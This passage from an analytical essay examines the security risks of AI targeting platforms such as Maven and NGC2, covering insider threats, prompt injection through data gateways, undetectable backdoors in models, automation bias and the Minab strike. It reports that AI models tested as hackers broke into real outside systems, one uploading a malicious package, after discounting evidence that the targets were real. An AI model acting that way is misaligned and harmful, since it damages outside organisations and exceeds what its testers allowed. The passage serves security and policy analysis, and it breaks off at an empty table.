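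Separation also doesn't stop people who are allowed on the network, such as Peter Williams at Trenchant. Jack Teixeira, a junior airman who looked after computers at a base in Massachusetts, posted classified documents in an online chat group until his arrest in 2023. If one in 20,000 of the 100,000 MSS users were willing to sell access, a foreign spy agency would have five potential recruits. The damage each could do would depend on how well the system limited individual users' access, and NGC2 lacked such limits in 2025.

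Outsiders may also be able to get in physically. DOT&E sends teams to try to enter military buildings, and nine such missions in fiscal 2025 found weaknesses at several sites that gave the teams access to computers. Attackers can also use radio. In fiscal 2023, according to DOT&E, "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. An army in the field can't do without radio. NGC2 uses private 5G, satellite links and ground links to keep scattered units connected, so an enemy at the front can at least detect its signals.

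AI targeting systems are also hard to protect because they can't work without outside data. Drone video, commercial satellite images and social media posts all have to enter the classified network through gateways called cross-domain solutions. These gateways can reject a file that has the wrong format or contains known malicious code. But they would pass a photograph of a misleading object or a document containing a prompt injection, because both are valid files. Data also leaves the network when MSS sends approved intelligence to allies, whose networks the Pentagon doesn't control.

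Separation also slows repairs, because staff must bring each software fix across the gap and approve it. Known flaws can therefore stay open longer than they would on an ordinary office computer. To speed up fixes, the Army approves a supplier's process once and then lets updates through without a fresh review each time. In October 2025 Garciga expected the Palantir cloud service that NGC2 relies on to receive this kind of approval, called a "continuous authority to operate". A doctored update like the one from SolarWinds would also arrive faster this way, unless someone still checks what is in it.

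### AI models that broke into real systems

In 2026 several AI companies learned that environments they believed were sealed were not. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by having them attack simulated targets. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers download code for their own products.

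Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign in these four cases that they had tried to hide what they did. Meta confirmed a similar intrusion, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

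For targeting systems, the models' skill matters more than their motives. The victims in these incidents were real organisations with real defences, and nobody had chosen them because they were easy. An intelligence service could give a model like this a particular target and help it break in, and officials already suspect Chinese hackers of using an AI-powered tool against the CIA and FBI. The incidents don't show that a model could get into a classified network, since there is no sign that any of the victims was as well defended as the Pentagon. They do show that leaving known flaws open has become riskier, because a model can try all 200 flaws flagged in an application, while a human hacker might not have time to work out which are usable.

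Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the case against Anthropic, said in June 2026 that he was worried about companies releasing "cyber weapons" and gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity the same week. Models that can hack can also help defenders, who can use them to find flaws in their own code before an enemy does. The Army owns or can inspect much of the software on NGC2, while a foreign hacker usually has to guess at it, so the Army ought to gain more from such tools, provided that it fixes the flaws they find.

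## Would the people who approve strikes notice a compromised system?

The main official safeguard in AI targeting is human approval. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told reporters that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. If so, an intruder who altered an entry in the Maven Smart System (MSS) would still have to get it past a human reviewer. How well this protects against tampering depends on what the reviewer can check and how much time they have.

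The person who approves a strike can have a small role. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, written after talks with Palantir in May 2026, describes software that can connect a sensor to a weapon once a person has approved the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets a loose standard, and most of it probably doesn't cover MSS. According to the Brennan Center, a weapon may meet the directive's requirement for "appropriate" human judgment if people have made broader decisions about where and how to use it.

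### What a reviewer can check

In the example of the launcher beside the road, the analyst looks at the drone picture under the yellow box, opens an intercepted radio call from the same spot, and reads a language model's summary that mentions a launcher. The three pieces of evidence agree, which sounds convincing, but the summary may only repeat the label on the box, which would leave the analyst with two. If an intruder controls what the platform displays, the analyst may have none.

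Evidence is independent if it reaches the reviewer by a route that the intruder would have to break into separately. The reviewer could phone the drone's crew, get a new picture directly from the satellite operator, or compare the target's database entry with an older copy. For a building, an internet search might be enough.

Analysts can catch some tampering by checking other evidence inside the platform. If an intruder has changed only a label, an analyst who watches the drone video will see that the "launcher" is a bus. This check fails only if the intruder has deeper access and can change or hide the video.

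MSS makes it easier to check one sensor against another, but may make analysts less likely to check the platform against separate systems. CSIS sees an advantage in letting users move between sensors without leaving the map, and concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. That is plausible for ordinary errors, which a second sensor often exposes, but CSIS did not consider tampering with the platform itself. Analysts worked more slowly when they collected printouts from different terminals, but an intruder would have had to tamper with several systems to give them consistent false information.

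### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026 shows how American reviewers dealt with a false entry. The entry was out of date, not the result of a hack, and no public account mentions an intruder.

Early reports put the death toll above 170, but more recent counts are lower. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and a UN mission counted 157 dead. The school once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separated the two by 2016, according to a report in Air Force Times. By the time of the strike, the school had its own website and was active on social media.

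The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated records still classified the building as military. One analyst had noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the note never reached the people preparing the strike. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, the two central failures were the missed note and computer systems that did not exchange information.

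Reviewers had several chances to catch the mistake behind the deadly strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure, based on interviews with former military officials. The compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the US has built up over decades and that military lawyers examine. People would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed wrong, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Unless the reviewers compared new images with old ones, they had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

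Accounts of AI's part in the strike have shifted. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources agreed. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search would have revealed the school. In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review in which investigators listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline overstates them.

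Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the Minab site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both could be true. An old list may have contained an error, the software may have passed it on with a high ranking, and people may have trusted the result. But this is a guess, because the Pentagon has not published its findings.

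Investigators from outside Central Command gave it their report in April. An official told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. The Associated Press reconstructed the strike itself, in an account that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026). The official findings were still unreleased as of 26 November, according to O'Connor.

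The false Minab entry stayed on file for years and passed every review before the strike, although anyone with a web browser could have found evidence against it. An intruder's false entry might survive too. But the Minab entry was so old that nobody had a reason to question it, whereas a recent change would stand out if someone compared the database with an older copy.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to MSS, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information in targeting. These changes should help against planted entries as well as outdated ones, because an intruder who alters a military database can't easily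 alter everything online that identifies a building as a school.

MSS still can't correct the military's official databases, so an error there can remain after the platform has flagged it. This is frustrating but has a security benefit. If MSS could rewrite the official records, an intruder in MSS might be able to as well, and analysts would lose one of the few sources they could check MSS against.

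### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it or a quick check would show it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, worries this bias could turn the approval of targets into "a mere formality".

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some of the students had a computerised aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges in front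 of them contradicted it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, is the closest experiment to a compromised targeting system. In two studies, more than 500 people saw ambiguous images, decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. An adversary who controlled the advice could presumably do more damage than random advice did, by saving the bad advice for the cases that mattered.

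*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a much larger study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. Those who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI may not be enough to make an analyst properly sceptical, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

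The participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, not professional targeting staff, and they had simple tasks and nothing at stake. Professionals know the subject better and may be harder to mislead, but they also work under pressure that the volunteers did not face. Media investigations cited by the Brennan Center found that Israeli analysts had not sufficiently corroborated AI-recommended targets in Gaza, partly because of immense pressure to approve them quickly.

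An older accident suggests that training can also strengthen the bias. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as an enemy missile. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which might have exposed the mistake, because some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived.

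### Faster than people can check

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that at such speeds it may be hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

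In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted lawmakers to ask how a system fails and whether investigators can audit its decisions afterwards. A small change in the input can produce a very different output from a statistical model. This would make tampering harder to recognise, because an odd recommendation might be a quirk of the model. The witness list on the hearing's official page, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, includes nobody from Palantir or the current Pentagon leadership, so the members did not hear from the people who run the reviews.

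An example with invented numbers shows how much the pace matters. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 recommendations an hour and 20 people review them. Each reviewer gets 50 an hour and has 72 seconds for each one. Suppose also that an intruder has made 1 in 500 recommendations false, so two false ones arrive every hour.

A reviewer who checks one randomly chosen entry against independent evidence has a 0.2 percent chance of picking a false one. After *n* checks, the chance of having found at least one is 1 − 0.998^*n*, which reaches 95 percent at about 1,500 checks. At 72 seconds each, those checks take 30 hours of work, or an hour and a half for the whole team. But 1,500 recommendations arrive in that time, so the team would have to check every one independently.

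The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every false entry they check. If they recognised only half, they would need about 3,000 checks. Reviewers would also struggle to phone a drone crew and get an answer in 72 seconds. If a proper check took 20 minutes, 1,500 checks would keep all 20 people busy for 25 hours, and about 50 false entries would arrive in that time.

Finding one false entry would not reveal the intruder. If 5 percent of the platform's entries were wrong by accident and 0.2 percent were planted, 1,500 checks would turn up about 75 ordinary mistakes and 3 planted ones. A busy reviewer would probably correct each error and move on. To detect the intrusion, somebody would have to collect the corrections and look for a pattern, such as several errors that all protected the same enemy unit.

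The real pace in Iran was slower, at about 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours, or 42 an hour. At that rate, 20 reviewers would have about 29 minutes for each target. Staff had also prepared many of the fixed targets long before the war. But a platform presumably recommends more targets than commanders strike, and the number of people who reviewed them isn't public. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who also testified at the hearing, told O'Connor that the time available for review was "exceedingly small".

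Random checks are also inefficient. Suppose a reliable record shows which entries someone has changed in the past week. If these are a tenth of the total and include all the false entries, then 1 in 50 of them is false, and about 150 checks among them give the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

### Does the software free time for checking?

Defenders of AI targeting reply that it gives people more time to think, because analysts can spend their hours judging evidence that software has collected. There is good evidence for the first half of this claim, that software saves time on collection. Drew Cukor's figure of 97 percent of staff time spent gathering data before such software existed is only an estimate, but it fits the other accounts. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites a general who credited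 AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

There is much less evidence that militaries spend the saved time on checking. The Army showed that a cell of 20 people could match the targeting output of one with more than 2,000. If the aim had been better checking, it might have kept 200 people and given each target ten times as much attention. The exercise did not measure whether the small cell caught more errors or fewer. Central Command's changes after Minab are better evidence because their purpose is checking, but nobody has published how many errors they have caught.

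*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after the AI was introduced. This is weak evidence about MSS today, because the first Maven algorithms used there were poor and harm can rise for many reasons. But it is a reason not to assume that the time AI saves leads to more careful strikes.

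Software also keeps records. A platform on which people view the evidence and approve strikes can log who saw what, when and for how long, which paper files and phone calls rarely allow. Investigators could use such a log to find reviewers who approved targets in five seconds, or to trace a false entry to the account that created it. Shared records might also have prevented the Minab strike, if the platform had shown the analyst's 2019 note beside the target.

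An early version of NGC2, the Army's new battlefield platform, did not log what its users did. Logs help only if someone reads them and they are stored where an intruder in the platform can't edit them. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer after a strike. If the system were compromised, that check would need evidence from outside the platform, because a false label that made a bus look like a launcher could also make its wreck look like a destroyed launcher.

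## Should AI models be built into surveillance and targeting at all?

Reviewers may miss a planted entry in an AI targeting system, and testers may miss a backdoor in the model that ranked it. People who accept both risks disagree about what to do. Leaders of the Pentagon and the US Army want to build the systems quickly and fix security problems as they go. Some companies, international bodies and researchers would build them but restrict what the AI does. Others would keep AI, or at least commercial AI, out of targeting.

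### Build quickly

In the Department of War's AI strategy, signed on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model does what people intend. He expected military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, and he wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release.

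Hegseth listed security approvals and testing among the "blockers" to eliminate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can now waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. An official who refuses to give data to the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

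The case for this approach is that every month of delay puts soldiers at risk. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argues that the side that senses a target, processes the data and strikes fastest wins. Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, credits the new battlefield platform NGC2 with letting the service move at "speed and acceptable risk", the U.S. Army reported. Soldiers using a prototype also find flaws that a design on paper would not reveal. The blunt internal memo of September 2025 concerned an early version of NGC2, and the Army says it fixed the problems before expanding the platform's use.

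These leaders also want AI systems to be secure. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect it. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. Officials had 120 days to write baseline security practices and standard testing methods. The memorandum calls for a test range for AI and partnerships with companies, which may include joint exercises in attacking models.

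The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* argues that organisations can adopt AI agents both quickly and securely. Many delay or abandon them because they have no strong security standards to rely on, so better standards would remove a reason to wait.

The Pentagon has so far put speed first. Hegseth set the 30-day target in January, but the standard testing methods were not due until October. Trump also told agencies to enforce the rule against outside interference "through contractual clauses or other means", but while a contract can stop a company from switching off its model, it can't stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking in.

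### Build within limits

No single organisation has set out this position in full. Some supporters want to bar certain uses of AI, and others want to restrict how engineers connect the models to other systems.

Anthropic's two limits bar the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, supported using AI for foreign intelligence and called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because the government can buy scattered records without a warrant and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons that use today's models, but wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

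Neither of the limits in Anthropic's contract is a security measure. They bind only the customer, so a foreign spy could still read the target list of a platform that obeyed both. The limit on autonomous weapons helps a little, because a person would have to approve any false target that an intruder planted.

In August 2026, the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed a joint call for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons but did not ask for a blanket ban, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). The Brennan Center wants Congress to restrict such weapons, limit the government's purchases of personal data, and require tests of risky AI before and during its use.

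Limiting how engineers connect the models does more to keep intruders from causing harm. In the launcher example, a narrow vision model could only mark the launcher on a drone picture, with no access to radio intercepts and no ability to change the target list. A language model could summarise reports for the analyst but not pass its summary to the software that ranks weapons. The person approving the strike would have to check at least one source outside the platform. The unit would practise regularly with the platform switched off so it could keep fighting after a break-in.

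Each of these restrictions has a drawback. A language model that sees only one kind of intelligence can't match a voice on the radio to a truck on the video, and practice without the platform takes time from other training. The Pentagon is also moving AI closer to strike decisions rather than separating the two. One of the seven flagship projects in Hegseth's strategy would develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution".

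### Keep AI out

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue on security grounds against putting commercial AI into military systems. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker works at the encrypted messaging service Signal. The paper covers the use of *foundation models*, general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, in intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

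They start from *traceability*, which militaries already require for other critical equipment. The buyer must be able to trace every component back to its origin, to be sure that nobody tampered with it on the way. A foundation model learns from an enormous quantity of web text, much of it by unknown writers, and its makers then pay people to score its answers and train it further on the scores. Any of those writers or scorers could be working for an adversary, and the buyer has no practical way to check them all.

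Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that the defences fail. Attackers can get around a model's safety training and can recover some of its training data just by asking it questions. Because foundation models were trained on personal information about civilians, an adversary could use them to find and target people. They conclude that it "may be impossible to guarantee the security" of these systems to the level military use requires.

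A government could train its own model on data it controls. Khlaaf has said commercial models are a much greater security threat than models built for military use, according to AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. But according to the 2024 paper, a military-only model would still make mistakes, and an adversary could still extract data from it by watching its outputs.

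Khlaaf and colleagues stop short of calling for a ban on all AI in targeting. They say it "may be necessary" to insulate military systems from commercial foundation models, and they ask governments to study whether a military-only model could work. They add that narrow models built for one military purpose can do that job better. Someone could therefore accept the whole paper and still support the narrow vision model in the launcher example. In more recent work on AI agents for cyber defence, the AI Now Institute went further and questioned whether agents can ever be fit for national security uses.

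Human rights groups are calling for a halt. In Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, 137 organisations, including Amnesty International, ask states to stop using AI in military targeting and companies to stop supplying it. Employees of Google and OpenAI also signed as individuals. The signatories argue, mainly on legal grounds, that at the speed and scale of AI targeting, armies cannot properly distinguish civilians from fighters or weigh the harm to civilians, and that no technical or procedural fix can currently change this. They don't discuss hackers. *Military-grade AI* (2026), by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, comes closer to the security argument when it says that these systems "cannot be properly checked".

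Other critics focus on surveillance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses Trump's memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The Brennan Center objects that the military can buy Americans' personal data in bulk without a judge's approval. Its concern is what the US government might do with the data, but the data would also be useful to a foreign government. If the Pentagon can combine purchased location records, social media posts and contacts into a profile of an American's life, an intruder could steal the completed profile.

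### The argument against wiretap mandates

Security researchers had already debated whether to build powerful access into a system that an adversary might enter. In 2014 and 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, called for the authorities to be able to read encrypted messages. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, among them Matthew Green and Bruce Schneier, replied in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They did not dispute that police may carry out lawful surveillance, but concluded that nobody had shown how to build the access the governments wanted without making everybody less safe.

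First, guaranteed police access would undo good security practice. Many messaging services use a new key for each conversation and then delete it, a practice called *forward secrecy*, so a thief who steals today's key can't read last year's messages. Police access requires somebody to keep a key, and whoever steals that key can read everything it ever protected. In some modern encryption, the same key also proves who sent a message, so the thief could forge messages too.

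Second, it would make software more complicated, and each new feature can interact with others to create flaws. This feature would also be hard to test, because police would normally use it in secret.

Third, the keys would be a concentrated target. Engineers usually protect a very valuable key by storing it offline or splitting it among several people, but both precautions are impractical when police want quick access.

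Besides the Vodafone taps in Greece, Abelson and colleagues cite two findings about flaws in wiretap equipment. In 2010 an IBM researcher showed that a Cisco design for intercepting internet traffic was insecure. By then, several European carriers had installed insecure versions. When the NSA examined telephone switches built to meet wiretap rules, it found security problems in every one submitted for testing. The paper also notes that in 1992 the FBI predicted that at most 40 percent of its wiretaps would be intelligible within three years. That did not happen, and the authorities later gained much better means of surveillance.

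The researchers objected that a mechanism which opens for the police will also open for anyone who obtains the same key, not that the engineering was too difficult in general. The usual reply is still that engineers have solved harder problems. Preneel, in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, quotes Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, who argued in 2018 that a country able to develop driverless cars should be able to design devices that are secure and also open to a court order. After Salt Typhoon, the digital rights group EFF (2024) wrote that no backdoor "only lets in good guys". Salt Typhoon supports the warning that wiretap systems attract spies, though the hackers seem to have entered the networks by means other than those systems.

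### How far the comparison goes

Much of this argument applies to AI targeting systems. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is a concentrated target because it combines enemy positions, friendly positions and the sources of both. It needs privileged accounts that work quickly for maintenance and emergencies. It relies on Palantir, model makers and cloud hosts, as the police rely on phone companies. A break-in may go unnoticed for a long time because few people are allowed to see the records and a planted target looks like an ordinary mistake.

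Keeping old data creates a further problem. In discussing forward secrecy, Abelson and colleagues point out that if police want access to a year of past messages, a year of messages is at risk. A targeting platform also keeps old data, because its users want to know where a launcher was last month, and language models find patterns over time in thousands of detections. If the platform deleted most detections after 30 days, an intruder could steal few older ones, but analysts would lose the longer patterns.

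In other respects the cases differ:

- The Pentagon owns the platform, decides how much to spend on protecting it, and suffers much of the harm if it fails. A phone company pays to protect wiretap systems that help the police, while its customers bear much of the risk.
- Pentagon staff use targeting systems on classified networks, but phone networks have to connect to the rest of the world.
- No law makes the public install anything. Abelson and colleagues worried that hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add police access to their products, whereas NGC2 involves about 60 companies that the Army can inspect or reject.
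- A rival may build the same thing. The FBI loses little if China can tap phones in China, but an American brigade could lose a battle if China's targeting system is faster.

The first difference is smaller than it looks, because civilians whose data the platform collects have no say in how well the Pentagon protects it, and civilians near a wrongly chosen target suffer the worst harm. Allies that send the Pentagon intelligence also depend on its security.

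The other three differences matter more. Phones work without a police key, so the public lost nothing when the key was rejected in 2015, and the police still had other methods. An army that rejects AI targeting gives up a capability that its opponent may keep. On the other hand, a break-in could do more harm to a targeting system, because stealing a wiretap list reveals secrets, while altering a target list might cause a missile to hit a school. The 2015 argument is therefore a good reason to expect break-ins and design for them, but it does not settle whether to build these systems at all.

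That depends on four narrower disagreements.

### Can a compromise be contained?

Supporters of limits assume that a break-in need not give an intruder everything, and in some cases it did not. The Energy Department said the infected SolarWinds update reached only its business networks. Ukraine said it stopped hackers who held captured army tablets before they learned where its forces were. Both accounts come from the victims, but American investigators and allied agencies examined the malware, and neither is implausible.

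The early NGC2 prototype let every user open everything, which shows how easily containment can fail. The Army says it has fixed this, but Pentagon policy now pushes staff towards sharing. Hegseth authorised the AI office to release any of the department's data, within security guidelines, to cleared users with a valid purpose, and refusing a request takes more effort than approving it. Trump's memorandum orders shared exchanges of data and models that staff can reach from several separately protected networks, so a tampered model in an exchange could end up on all of them.

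After discovering an intruder, the Pentagon would need to find every strike that the intruder might have influenced. Newcastle University (2026) describes a US airstrike in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior official said at the time that AI targeting had played a part, but the military has since said that it can't tell which of its strikes involved AI. Without records of which strikes used a compromised model, investigators would have to review every strike made while the intruder went unnoticed. At the pace of the Iran war, about 340 strikes a day, that would be roughly 10,000 strikes after 30 days. If records showed that the model had contributed to a tenth of them, investigators would have about 1,000 to review.

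The Maven Smart System may keep better records than the systems in use in 2024, and if it doesn't, Palantir could add them fairly cheaply. Containment can probably work well against an intruder who steals one analyst's login, if the platform enforces limits on what each analyst sees. It will work less well against false data, because a false target can lead to an irreversible strike before anyone discovers the intruder.

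### Can anyone vet a commercial model?

The third position rests heavily on the claim that nobody can verify that a model is free of hidden backdoors. The TrojAI programme found no way of detecting them that scales to the largest language models. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that adversaries have a growing incentive to compromise these models as agencies build them into intelligence analysis and military operations. Resilience Media (2026) reports that some researchers have planted backdoors in a model's architecture, the structure that its numbers fit into, as well as in its training data. Checking the data alone would miss the backdoors in the architecture.

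The Pentagon's deadline makes vetting harder because testers have 30 days from a model's public release to learn how it behaves, try to attack it and report what they found. They must start again when the next version comes out.

On the other side, the Pentagon tests each model before using it, as Judge Rita Lin noted in the Anthropic case. Those tests could miss a backdoor, but no test can prove that a complicated product has no flaws, and the military still buys aircraft and radios.

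*Mind the Gap* overstates how reliably attacks succeed. It says researchers have persistently shown that they can always construct attacks that work on all existing foundation models. In the Gray Swan competition on prompt injection, attackers beat every model at least once, but the vast majority of attempts failed, and some newer models have done much better. The paper is right that a determined attacker may eventually get through. How much this matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and what the model can do once compromised.

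The paper does not account for one security advantage of commercial models. Millions of people use these models, and researchers and criminals search them for flaws, so their makers learn of many weaknesses and can fix them in the next version. A secret military model would have far fewer testers. It would also be expensive to build from trustworthy text alone, because a language model needs far more text than any armed force has written and checked.

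Narrow vision models are easier to vet than large language models because they are smaller and learn from far less data, which supports using them where they are good enough. Nobody can yet certify that a large commercial language model has no backdoor, so the buyer has to rely on limiting what the model can do. A backdoor can do limited harm if the model only writes summaries that an analyst checks against the originals, but it is far more dangerous in an agent that can change the target list.

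### How much is speed worth?

There is good public evidence that AI speeds up targeting, and the strongest comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises with a cell of 20 people. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that the exercises then aimed for 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. It says the American commander in the Iran war seemingly confirmed that this goal had been met, by saying that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. That comment does not confirm the figure, because it was about how long a process takes, not how many decisions people make in an hour.

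It is less clear how much the speed is worth. With Maven's help, American officers passed Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and far more on the busiest, according to Kraus, though these figures count tips rather than destroyed targets. Still, finding more targets sooner is clearly valuable for an army that is outnumbered and short of artillery. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps, thought the United States had no choice: "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." This argument is strongest if the United States might soon fight China. It is weaker for a war like the one against Iran, in which US forces were in little danger of losing because their targeting was too slow.

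Supporters also say that faster analysis saves civilians. In 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed AI for drone video. A model might have detected something the crew missed. During an American raid, an early Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. But that early software was often wrong, and nobody has tested how it would have performed on the Kabul video.

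Hegseth's strategy combines two kinds of speed with different tradeoffs: how fast a soldier can find and strike a target, and how fast the Pentagon installs a new model. Extra testing delays the second, but the military loses only the new model's advantage over the one already in use. If a new model makes analysts 10 percent faster, 60 more days of testing would lose about 1.6 percent of a year's work. That could matter in a desperate war, but in peacetime it is a small loss compared with the benefit of finding a serious flaw.

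The Pentagon could reply that new models are often safer. Newer versions of Claude resisted prompt injection much better than those from a year earlier, so delaying an upgrade would leave troops with an assistant that is easier to deceive. This is a good reason to replace a vulnerable model quickly, but a weaker reason to skip testing its replacement, which could carry a new backdoor.

Rushed products can also fail to deliver the speed they promise. According to the Brennan Center, autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam with fairly basic techniques, and Ukraine has made only limited use of them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies could gradually accept less human judgment and treat a model's probability as a legal assessment. If so, some of the measured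 speed comes from people skipping checks they used to make.

### Were the older systems safer?

The case for keeping AI out depends partly on what armies would use instead, and the older systems were not secure either. Abelson and colleagues recount that in 2003 intruders took specifications for the Army's helicopter mission-planning systems and for Army and Air Force flight-planning software. The flash-drive infection of 2008 and the auditors' 2018 report on new weapon systems are further evidence of weak military security.

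Older methods also kill the wrong people. The false Minab entry came from an old database, and the Kabul strike shows that people watching video without AI can badly misjudge what they see.

The old arrangement nonetheless had no AI model for an adversary to poison or deceive, and a break-in at one system did not open the others. The one relevant test result also favours older software. The Army's earlier command-post software has a published rating as survivable and NGC2 has none, though this does not show that NGC2 is worse.

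Nobody has published how often intruders have got into the older targeting systems or MSS. A fair guess is that the older systems were easier to enter and that each break-in did less damage.

An army also can't easily return to older methods, because it no longer has the staff, and each year fewer officers remember how. Keeping a manual fallback costs money even if nobody uses it, because staff have to be trained and available.

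### Which answers lead to which position

Invented numbers can show how the four disagreements combine. In this example, a targeting platform is worth 10 units a year more than the older methods, before counting break-ins. Each year it has a 5 percent chance of a serious compromise, which would do 400 units of harm, so the average loss is 20 units a year. Limits reduce the platform's value by 30 percent but prevent three quarters of the harm. The older methods lose 3 units a year to break-ins. The table gives the average yearly result.

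| Assumption | Build quickly | Build within limits | Keep older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
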